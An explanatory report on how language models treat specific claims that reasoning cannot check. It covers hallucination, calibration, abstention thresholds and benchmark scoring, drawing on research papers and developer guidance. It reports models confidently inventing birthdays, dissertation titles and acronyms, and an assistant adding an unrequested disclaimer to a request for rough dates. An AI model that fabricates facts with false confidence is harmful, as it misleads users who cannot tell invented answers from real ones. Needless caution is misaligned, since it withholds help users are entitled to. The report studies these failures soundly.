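# How language models should treat specific claims that reasoning alone cannot verify

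## Claims that reasoning can check and claims that it cannot

People ask chat assistants built on language models for facts, and also discuss facts of their own with them, such as the terms of a lease, a diagnosis or a quarrel at work. An assistant can check some of these claims by logic or general knowledge. Others, such as a stranger's birthday, what somebody said at a private meeting or which shop closed last week, concern one person, event, place or object and cannot be deduced from other facts. In this report, a claim of this kind is called a particular. Only a record or a witness can settle it, and an assistant often has neither.

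Suppose a user types three statements: "36 plus 59 is 94", "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain", and "my landlord repainted the stairwell on 3 May".

An assistant can find that the sum is wrong by adding. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added these same two numbers. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total and another worked out the last digit. The rough estimate alone might not rule out 94, but the last digit does, because 6 and 9 make 15. Writing out the steps also helps. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right number, 1.

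An assistant can check the claim about the mountain by reasoning from physics it remembers. Water boils when its vapour pressure reaches the pressure of the surrounding air, and air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

The model cannot learn about the stairwell by reasoning about landlords, paint or the month of May. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this difference in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether each of 13 models had stored them by showing it the original passage up to the missing name or date. Then they asked plain questions, with and without time to think. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts the model had stored but could not produce at once. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts the model had not stored, and some of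 those successes may be educated guesses or facts the storage test missed.

None of these questions called for a chain of deductions, so thinking must have worked mainly as a search of memory. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why such a search succeeds. Extra computation helps by itself. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the repeated words "Let me think", its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, against 20.6% with no reasoning. Recalling related facts helps more, but a model that invents one of those facts is more likely to get the final answer wrong. In the stairwell case, the fact was never in the model's memory, so longer thinking can't retrieve it and gives the model more chances to make something up.

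### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call these two kinds of claim systematic facts and arbitrary facts. A systematic fact follows from a rule. Their example is 572 < 120523, and another is the weekday of a given date. An arbitrary fact follows from no rule, so a model can learn it only by seeing it stated. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A model that has seen enough inequalities can judge a new one, but it can't work out what Wilkins ate from any number of sentences about other people's lunches.

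Kalai and colleagues later turned this into a definition. Each question *c* has a set of possible answers, *R*, and chance picks the correct one, with every member of the set equally likely and each question independent of all the others. It follows that

P(a given answer to *c* is correct | the answers to all other questions) = 1 / (number of answers in *R*).

Ignoring leap years, *R* contains 365 possible dates for a person's birthday, and only one is right. Reasoning cannot narrow them down, so someone who had memorised every other birthday on Earth would still have a 1 in 365 chance of guessing this one.

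Background knowledge can narrow down most real facts, but the rest of the information has to come from a record. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year an institution was founded. General knowledge places it between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 candidates. Identifying the right one takes roughly 9 bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. On the same scale, a birthday takes 8.5 bits and a weekday takes 2.8.

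Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, also draw the line gradually. They accept that some facts are arbitrary, such as *The Shining* coming out in 1977, but add a middle band of unseen claims, which the data makes more likely than noise without settling them. They had in mind scientific conjectures, such as which chemical formula will have a desired property, though everyday particulars can fall in this band too. If the user mentioned in April that the landlord had bought ten litres of white paint, the stairwell claim becomes more likely but remains unsettled.

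General knowledge can sometimes refute a specific claim. Nobody has a birthday on 31 February, and no stairwell was repainted on Tuesday 3 May 2026, because that day was a Sunday. Sometimes it only makes a claim unlikely, such as the claim that one man painted twelve storeys in a morning. Usually it can't settle the matter. We know that landlords repaint stairwells, for example, but not whether one did so on a particular date.

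Even an open question has a base rate, which is how often something is true in similar cases. An assistant that knows nothing about a stranger can put the probability that they were born on a Tuesday at 1 in 7 (in fact slightly more, since hospitals schedule fewer births for weekends). That estimate is good, but it is a poor reason to state that the stranger was born on a Tuesday, which would be false about six times in seven.

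The basis for a claim is whatever gives a model a reason to think the claim true or false. It can be a memory from training, general knowledge, a page the model has just read or a person's report. For the stranger's weekday, the only basis is that a week has seven days.

### Four situations in which the basis may be missing

A public fact can still be rare in a model's training text. Kalai and colleagues contrast Einstein's birthday, which appears on countless pages, with one that a newspaper printed once, in an obituary. A model may store a rare fact but fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Recall also depends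 on the direction of the question. For example, a model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. These are all encyclopedia facts, and a model is probably less likely to store a fact that never reached Wikipedia, or to recall it if stored.

Other facts are too new for a model to have learned. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for that model, gives 30 April 2026, and Anthropic lists June 2026 for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. In December 2026, each therefore lacks roughly the last half-year or more. Knowledge also thins out before the training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines a "reliable" cutoff as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most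 extensive and reliable", and gives February 2025 for the older Claude Haiku 4.5, but *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, also from Anthropic, says that model's data runs to July 2025. Knowledge of those last five months is probably thin because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about research articles, which hardly anyone else mentions for the first day or so.

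Other claims concern private facts that are not publicly recorded, such as the claim about the stairwell. A larger model would not have stored that fact, and a search engine would not find it. A tenant, a neighbour, or someone willing to show an invoice can settle it.

Local facts, unlike private ones, have a public record in one or two places. The two kinds are easy to confuse because a model usually can't recall either. Kalai and Vempala mention the notes of public meetings, which are full of unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else. The closing of a village shop may be recorded only in one line of the council minutes and a notice on the shop's own page.

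These differences affect whether retrieval can help. Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, and giving them to the model as it answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) accordingly separates models that rely on their own parameters from models that can consult outside sources. Retrieval suits a rare public fact or a recent event, and it may work for a local fact if the minutes are online. A web search will not find the date on which a particular landlord painted a particular stairwell.

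A question can fall under several of these headings. For example, the question of which shop closed last week is both local and recent. An assistant that recalls nothing cannot tell from that alone why the information is missing. It can often tell from the question, because it has general knowledge of what people write down. They usually record births, company accounts and football scores, but hardly ever details about stairwells.

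### Claims made and claims received

An assistant makes a claim when it answers a question about somebody's birthday with a date, and it receives a claim when a user tells it about the stairwell. The assistant may be missing the same kind of information in both cases, but it has different evidence available.

A model that makes a claim about a private person can draw only on its memory and whatever it retrieves. If neither contains the answer, any specific answer is a guess, and a false guess presented as fact is called a hallucination. When a person makes the claim to the model, the model also has that person's report as evidence. A report taken as a reason to believe what it says is called testimony. The tenant has walked up those stairs, and the message makes 3 May, previously one date among 365, far more probable than any other. So it would be odd for an assistant to hold the tenant's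 statement to the standard that applies to its own guesses. Web pages also supply claims, but the assistant may have little idea who wrote them.

An assistant can also mishandle the claims it receives, by accepting a false one or disputing a true one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built an automatic grader for assistants' replies that must account for both errors, so it first classifies what users say. It labels a claim "Invalid" if evidence refutes it, "Unsupported" if it is empirical but lacks adequate support, and "Unverifiable" if it concerns personal or subjective experience that nobody can establish from outside. Further labels cover claims that are true, partly true, contested among experts, or matters of faith and values.

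The stairwell example fits this scheme a little awkwardly, because wet paint is not subjective and the neighbours could confirm the date. The claim is unverifiable for the assistant in that conversation because it has no photograph or invoice to check. This seems the more useful sense of "unverifiable" for particulars, since it depends on what evidence the checker can access. What a model already knows about the subject of a claim should also affect how it treats the claim.

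### How a model stores facts and comes to invent a date

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual word more probable. After this has been repeated over trillions of words, the same parameters hold grammar, arithmetic and a great many facts. The facts are stored largely in parts of the network called MLP layers, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rate at which models store them as close to the theoretical best. These layers work somewhat like a lookup table. Given an internal pattern that represents "Einstein" and "birthday", they produce a pattern that favours "14 March".

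According to earlier measurements cited by Li, a language model stores 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. A birthday therefore takes up at least two to four parameters, and no clever technique can reduce that. Developers keep finding ways to fit more reasoning ability into fewer parameters, but when Li compared 100 models with known release dates, the newer ones answered no more of his obscure factual questions than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the split between systematic and arbitrary facts is a real feature of these systems as well as a convenient theory. A small new model can correct the sum and explain the mountain about as well as a much larger old one, but it will still store far fewer birthdays.

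As Anthropic points out, training always requires a model to guess the next word, even when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. After "she was born on", the probable continuations are dates, so a model that has learned English will supply one whether or not it knows her birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

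Language models invent answers to some kinds of question more often than others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made up 200 subjects for each of 15 kinds of question and asked four fairly small models about them. Because the subjects did not exist, the right response was always to decline. Yet when asked which constellation the invented star "Bolo-03459" is in, a model answered Scorpius, and when asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, it answered the United States. The models invented answers most often when the relation between subject and answer was close to linear, meaning that one fixed formula roughly converts the model's internal pattern for a subject into its pattern for the answer. Such a formula gives an output even for a subject that does not exist, which would explain the result. The evidence is a correlation (between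 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model), so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Developers train assistants to resist this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found a circuit that is on by default and makes the model respond that it has too little information to answer. A familiar name switches the circuit off, so the model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". If the name is familiar but the model has stored nothing else about the person, the circuit still switches off and the model makes up an answer.

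If this holds for other models, they are more likely to invent details about something half-familiar, such as a rare public fact, than about something wholly unknown, such as a stranger's stairwell. One case that Li followed for years seems to fit this pattern. Hackergame is a computer-security contest at a Chinese university, and its puzzles have odd Chinese titles. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had stored the fact that the contest existed, but it made up puzzle names when asked for them. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest. Both answers could be equally fluent, so a reader without the official list could not have told the real titles from the invented ones.

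Training rewards fluency. Kalai and Vempala observe that "sandwich" is a good suggestion for a phone keyboard to make after "tuna", but a model that writes a whole sentence about Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich for lunch has almost certainly made the event up. They also derived a lower bound on how often a model trained purely for prediction must invent such things.

### Calibration and discrimination

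An unsure assistant can state its confidence as a number. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers given at that level that are right. The standard illustration, which Kalai and Vempala take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is that it should rain on about 30% of the days that a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

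A model's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as Yona and colleagues show with a simple case. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives 60% confidence for every answer and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell the 40 wrong answers from the 60 right ones.

Another model also gets 60 of its 100 answers right. It marks 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 54 are correct, and the other 40 at 15%, of which 6 are correct. It is just as well calibrated, and a user who ignores every answer marked 15% avoids 34 of the 40 errors and loses only 6 correct answers. A model can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated, as it would be if it gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one.

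An assistant can be calibrated about specific claims without knowing anything about the individual case. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, and an assistant that answers "1 in 7" whenever someone asks whether a stranger was born on a Tuesday is very nearly so. To give more accurate answers, the assistant needs information about the particular stranger, such as a stored date of birth, a page that gives it, or a statement from the stranger's mother.

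## The case for saying "I don't know"

An assistant that has not learned a date and cannot look it up or ask anyone can still decline to answer. Researchers call this abstention, and the simplest way to do it is to say "I don't know". The main argument for abstaining is that readers usually cannot tell an invented answer from a remembered one, as with the Hackergame puzzle titles.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and placed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles, from Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. All three made up the title. Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT's answer is probably the most misleading, because a reader who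 checked the university would find it correct and might trust the rest.

Extra detail can make an invented answer more convincing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked what PGGB stands for, answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and said it was traded on the New York Stock Exchange. An attentive reader might notice that the initials don't match, but an invented birthday has no similar mismatch to notice.

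People who can spot a false detail in a model's answer mostly knew the subject already and didn't need to ask. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on the details of his own life because he knows them well enough to pick out the false ones. A stranger reading the models' biographies of him would have had to look up every line.

A false answer also does more harm than a missing one. Someone who wants to write to a former landlord will look elsewhere for the address if the model says "I don't know", but will send the letter to the wrong place if the model invents one. A reader who catches one false date also has reason to doubt the model's other dates, including the correct ones.

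Kalai and colleagues dispute the view that language models inevitably make things up. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions from a fixed database, does calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would be of little use as an assistant, but it would never invent a fact such as someone's birthday. Developers therefore have some control over how much a system guesses.

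### What Anthropic tells Claude Fable 5.1

Developers can ask for abstention in a system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page that reproduces the English text, gives the instructions for that model as of 1 September 2026. When Claude states a web address, identifier, specific figure, name or fact that it cannot verify, it should say at that point that it cannot verify it. If it has no real basis for such a detail, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing".

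These instructions treat having a weak basis differently from having no basis. Claude may give a half-remembered population figure with a warning, but it should not offer any date for a stranger's stairwell. Anthropic does not define a "real basis", so the model has to judge the cases in between.

The instruction about people's names is stricter. Claude should not use a name that the person has not given, even if it could infer one from an email address, username or handle. An address that begins "maria.lopez" is fairly good evidence that the user is called Maria, but Claude still should not use the name. Anthropic explains that "a name Claude supplies is a claim about who someone is", which Claude cannot verify. Similarly, under the same prompt, Claude must not suggest a mental-health diagnosis that the user has not mentioned.

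The sentences on figures, names and saying "I don't know" were new. In its prompt for the previous model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had asked Claude only to say when it was unsure of something it recalled and to suggest a web search. Anthropic gives no reason for the change, but a developer would be unlikely to add such sentences if the model already behaved that way reliably.

The September prompt shows what one developer wanted its assistant to do at that time, but not whether the assistant did it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the published text covers the Claude website and mobile apps but not the coding tool Claude Code or the office tool Claude Cowork, and that Anthropic leaves parts of the full prompt unpublished. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and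 Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that these tests help explain why models still guess despite much work to stop them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a mistake.

Under that scoring, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so any answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, or about 0.003. Students have the same incentive to bluff on exams, but outside school they tend to learn that bluffing has bad consequences. A model that developers judge mainly by exams is always in what the paper calls "test-taking"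 mode.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. But its guidelines suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors, so "I don't know" may score below a partly invented answer.

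Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

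They then told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. It had scored lower in the first run because it declined more questions, not because it knew less. Only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess were right, so declining had lost it a few correct answers but mostly avoided wrong ones.

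The scores matter because developers use them to choose training data, designs and methods. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Accuracy fell in all four models, with GPT-5's dropping from 49% to 42%, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But when the researchers subtracted a point for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, and the other three models improved as well.

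This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing the incentive causes. Training on next-word prediction already leads models to make things up before anyone runs a benchmark. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though declining to answer lowered its scores, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure.

### Deriving a confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

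*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Answering pays if this is greater than 0, which means that *p* must be greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L*.

Suppose that the examiner wants models to answer only when their chance of being right is above some level *t*, the confidence threshold. The examiner sets the penalty to

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

The condition becomes *p* / (1 − *p*) > *t* / (1 − *t*). Since *p* / (1 − *p*) increases with *p*, this holds exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

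With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points, which cancels out three right answers. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, a mistake that the 2026 version corrects.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, compared with +0.6 under ordinary scoring. Abstaining earns 0 under both.

| Chance of being right | Average score, errors free | Average score, errors cost 3 |
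|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

An examiner can get the same effect by giving partial credit for "I don't know". A right answer scores 1, an error scores 0 and "I don't know" scores the threshold *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a model should answer only if it thinks it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they found it easier to explain.

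Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.2. A blind guess has the same chance of being right, so the penalty removed only the expected gain from blind guessing. A threshold of 0.75 requires much greater confidence.

Kalai and colleagues add that each test question should state the threshold, in established benchmarks as well as in special tests for hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty chosen, and developers can argue about which choice is fair. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every threshold by guessing when errors carry no penalty and holding back when the penalty is high.

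### Who should set the threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be. They contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up load limit for a lift.

The same algebra works with real consequences in place of points. Let *B* be how much better off a right answer leaves the user than no answer, and *H* how much worse off a wrong answer leaves them. Answering helps on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which gives a threshold of

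*t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If a wrong load limit would do 99 times as much harm as a right one would do good, the assistant should be more than 99% sure before it gives a number. In a pub quiz where wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth writing down. Anthropic's strict instruction about names also makes sense on this view, because greeting a user by name does so little good that even a small risk of using the wrong name justifies leaving it out.

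So the threshold should vary with the stakes, but it is less clear who should set it. A developer can choose a default, but it has to suit both the pub quiz and the lift. The user usually knows the stakes best and can say "just guess" or "I need to be certain". Otherwise the model has to infer them from the question. Kalai and colleagues thought it impractical to base test penalties on real harms, which differ between problems, applications and groups of users. Their tests therefore measure whether a model can follow a threshold it is given, whereas an assistant in daily use has to estimate the threshold itself.

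A single threshold also doesn't account for the size and direction of an error. Overstating a lift's capacity is more dangerous than understating it, and a birthday that is off by one day may be close enough for a horoscope but not for a passport form.

Even a well-chosen threshold depends on how well the model estimates its own chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues stated thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four leading models they tested scored below zero on average, worse than if they had answered nothing.

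These difficulties mostly arise when an answer has a weak basis. A blind guess at a stranger's birthday is worth making only if a wrong date does less than 1/364 as much harm as a right date does good. Hardly any real questions meet that condition, so an assistant can decline to make such guesses even if no one has settled the exact threshold.

### When a weak guess is welcome

Users sometimes want a rough answer and say so. In a post about Claude Fable 5, Willison describes asking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to list his open-source projects with "a rough date" for each release. The reply began with a disclaimer that the model had no reliable list. Willison had asked only for approximate dates and could have corrected a wrong one at a glance. An assistant is being unhelpful if it holds such a request to the standard of certainty a lift engineer needs.

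The argument from indistinguishable answers is weaker here because this reader can tell the answers apart. The same goes for someone trying to recall the title of a film they once saw. They will probably recognise the right title, and a wrong suggestion wastes a few seconds of their time. In the formula, *H* is small, so the threshold is lower.

The confidence threshold also applies to how specific an answer is. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often needlessly specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". A model that is 20% sure of the day may be 90% sure of the season, so it can leave out the day and still give the user a useful answer.

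Neither reply helps if the model has no basis at all for an answer. Kalai and colleagues imagine an assistant saying it is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. The figure is accurate, but the date is no more useful than one the user could have picked at random.

### Whether people learn to ignore refusals

People might stop paying attention to "I don't know", as they do to an alarm that keeps going off for no reason, though the evidence for this is thin. Kalai and colleagues mention in passing that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and they treat this as a reason to withhold doubtful answers. They have a point, since a reader can skip a caveat and act on the date beside it, which a refusal would leave out. But a user who tires of refusals can tell the assistant to guess, or switch to one that guesses without being told. Competition for users would then reward guessing, much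 as the benchmarks do.

How often a careful assistant has to refuse depends on what people ask it. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, which are deliberately hard (one is about the years in which Santa Anna was vice president). Someone who wants help with a cover letter would presumably see far fewer refusals. The assistant must also refuse selectively. If it said "I don't know" to everything, it would never state a falsehood, but users couldn't learn from its refusals which facts are hard to find.

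A refusal can be short and still useful. Anthropic asks Claude to keep caveats brief, and when users ask about message limits, to say that it doesn't know and give the address of the support site. An assistant asked when the stairwell was painted could likewise say that it has no record of the work and that the landlord or the painter's invoice could supply the date.

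## The case for answering and stating the uncertainty

A model that declines to answer also withholds answers it would have got right. Yona and colleagues describe a model that is 60% confident in each of its 100 answers and gets 60 right, but can't distinguish those from the 40 wrong ones. To avoid every error, it would have to withhold all 100 answers, including the 60 right ones. In their simulation of a model with more varied confidence, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% still meant withholding about half of the correct answers.

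One proposal is to count only confident errors as hallucinations, meaning false information that a model gives without suitable qualification. On this definition, a model that writes "it may have been 1961, but I'm not sure" has not hallucinated, even if the true year was 1958. It has offered a hypothesis that the user can check. Under this proposal, a model should give its best answer and express as much doubt as it has internally, which is called faithful uncertainty. Its proponents compare this to the way patients trust a doctor who separates a firm diagnosis from one she is still testing.

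A wrong date can still do harm under the new definition. The proposal works only if hedges reflect how uncertain each answer is and readers act on them. A model that put "I think" in front of everything would meet neither condition, which is why Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging.

### Estimating doubt by asking again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Researchers use this to estimate its internal doubt. They take one answer, *A*, ask the question again several times, and count the replies that contradict *A*:

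confidence in *A* = 1 − (replies that contradict *A*) / (all replies).

Suppose a user asks when a village school opened and the model answers 1961. Asked ten more times, it gives 1961 four times, 1960 twice, 1962 twice, and 1963 and 1957 once each. Six replies contradict the original answer, so the model's confidence in 1961 is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. Replies with different wording, such as "I think it was 1961" and "September 1961", still count as agreement.

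Ten tries give only a rough estimate. If a model outputs 1961 40% of the time in the long run, it will do so between two and six times in about nine out of ten such tests. The count is therefore precise enough to distinguish a firm answer from a scattered one, but not 40% from 50%. The method also takes about eleven times as much computation per question, so it is more practical for testing a model's wording than for using with every reply.

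Yona and colleagues estimate how likely a reader would think each claim is to be true, judging from its wording alone. Another language model usually stands in for the reader. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between that estimate and the model's confidence, averaged over the claims in the reply. Suppose a model is 40% confident that a school opened in 1961. If it writes "The school opened in 1961" and a reader takes this as 95% likely, the gap is 0.55 and the score is 0.45. If it writes "It may have been 1961" and the reader takes this as 45% likely, the gap is 0.05 and the score is 0.95.

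Current models do badly on this test. When results are averaged evenly across confidence levels, the leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and a model whose wording was unrelated to its confidence would score 0.5.

### Why doubt is easier to know than truth

Anyone with access to a model can measure how often it would repeat "1961", without the record or witness needed to confirm that the school opened that year. This is why Yona and colleagues think faithful uncertainty is achievable in principle, even if no model ever learns to separate all its true answers from its false ones. It also gives "I am confident" a definite, checkable meaning, which is that the model would probably give the same answer again.

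The count would have caught DeepSeek-V3's inventions about Adam Kalai's birthday, since each of its three dates contradicted the other two.

But a hedge of this kind only describes the model's confidence, when the user wanted to know about the school. Suppose a local newspaper misprinted the opening year as 1951 and several websites copied it. A model trained on those pages might answer 1951 every time, and wording faithful to its confidence would then present the error as fact. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them.

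A model can also be consistently wrong without having read anything wrong. When Lu and colleagues asked a model about "Tedoso Hall", which they had made up, it placed the hall in the United States. If it did so on every attempt, the count of matching answers would indicate complete confidence about a building that doesn't exist. Agreement measures how concentrated a model's guesses are. Guesses about a birthday can be spread across 365 dates, whereas guesses about a country may all name the same one. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, which makes a model abstain when two of its answers disagree, has the same weakness.

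Some researchers expect better methods to find a signal of truth inside the model, which would catch at least some of these errors. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every rare fact. They argue that models should use the confidence signals they already have.

### Giving a less specific answer

A model can express doubt by making a less specific claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) recommends this partly because hedging words are ambiguous. A reader can't tell what probability "likely" or "I guess" stands for. Even "an 80% chance" could mean the model's confidence or how often such answers are right, and those can differ. In the paper's example, a model that would have answered "possibly Los Angeles" to a question about the largest US city says "a coastal city" instead. The model can state this vaguer claim without a hedge, and it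 is true of New York, the correct answer.

On this view, "I don't know" is the vaguest possible answer, since it rules nothing out, and other answers fall between it and an exact date. Suppose that in the village school example "1961" has a 40% chance of being right, "the early 1960s" 85%, and "after 1945" 99% (these figures are invented). An assistant with a confidence threshold of 75% should say "the early 1960s", the most specific answer that clears the threshold. At 90% it should say "after 1945", and at 99.5% it should say that it doesn't know.

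Building the ladder and finding the true percentages is the hard part. Jiang and colleagues start by sampling 100 answers to each question from a small model, Llama-3-8B. A larger model, GPT-4o, then groups the answers that mean the same thing, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and the software counts the answers in each group.

The first set contains the most common answer. GPT-4o builds each later set by adding to the previous one the answers closest in meaning to those already included, even if others are more frequent. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, GPT-4o adds 2019 before 2016, because a short phrase can cover 2019 and 2020 but can hardly cover 2016 and 2020.

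GPT-4o then writes one claim for each set. The claim should be true if any answer in the set is right and false otherwise. GPT-4o tended to leave out answers it recognised as wrong, so the researchers told it to summarise the beliefs of an agent that makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked 53 of these claims by hand. Of the answers a claim allowed, 81% belonged to its set, and the claims allowed 91% of the answers in their sets.

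So far the method has measured only how often the small model gives each answer. If 85 of its 100 answers fall in the early 1960s, the chance that the school opened then may still be far below 85%. The last step uses questions with known answers. For each possible rule, such as "the claim must cover 85 of the 100 answers", the researchers measure how often the resulting claims are wrong. A statistical test then keeps only the rules whose error rate is very probably below a chosen limit. This step comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use known cases to decide how wide a prediction has to be. The guarantee applies to the average over many similar questions, not to any single answer, and it no longer holds if users ask about different things from the test questions.

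The method can make an answer true by removing useful detail, as it did with the singer Pepi Litman's birthplace. The small model first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. "A major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong. The claim became true only when it was widened to such a center anywhere in Ukraine, which would be of little use to a reader who wanted to know the city.

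On the SimpleQA benchmark, these vaguer claims were right much more often than the exact answers the model gave when it instead abstained on the questions it was least confident about. When its claims were vague enough, the small model scored higher than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of the questions right. This comparison favors the vaguer claims, because the grader accepted any relevant claim that was consistent with the truth. As the claims became more accurate, they also became steadily less informative by a separate measure. Simply asking the model to be vaguer worked worse, and its answers soon carried little information.

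The user's purpose determines whether a broad answer or a specific, hedged one is more useful. "The early 1960s" is enough for a caption under an old photograph. Someone searching an archive may prefer "possibly 1961" because it gives them a year to check first. An assistant can also combine the two and write "in the early 1960s, possibly 1961".

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), which describes how the company's models should behave, combines hedging with abstention. Under it, a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should be more explicit when its doubt is greater or a wrong answer could cause more harm. This is a guideline, the document's weakest level of authority, so the context of a conversation can override it.

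If the model has no leading guess, it should say "I don't know" or something similar. If it has a leading guess that could well be wrong, it should use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". It can also name the source of the doubt, as in "if my information is up to date". It should not give percentages unless a user or developer asks. OpenAI lists private information among the reasons a definite answer may be impossible.

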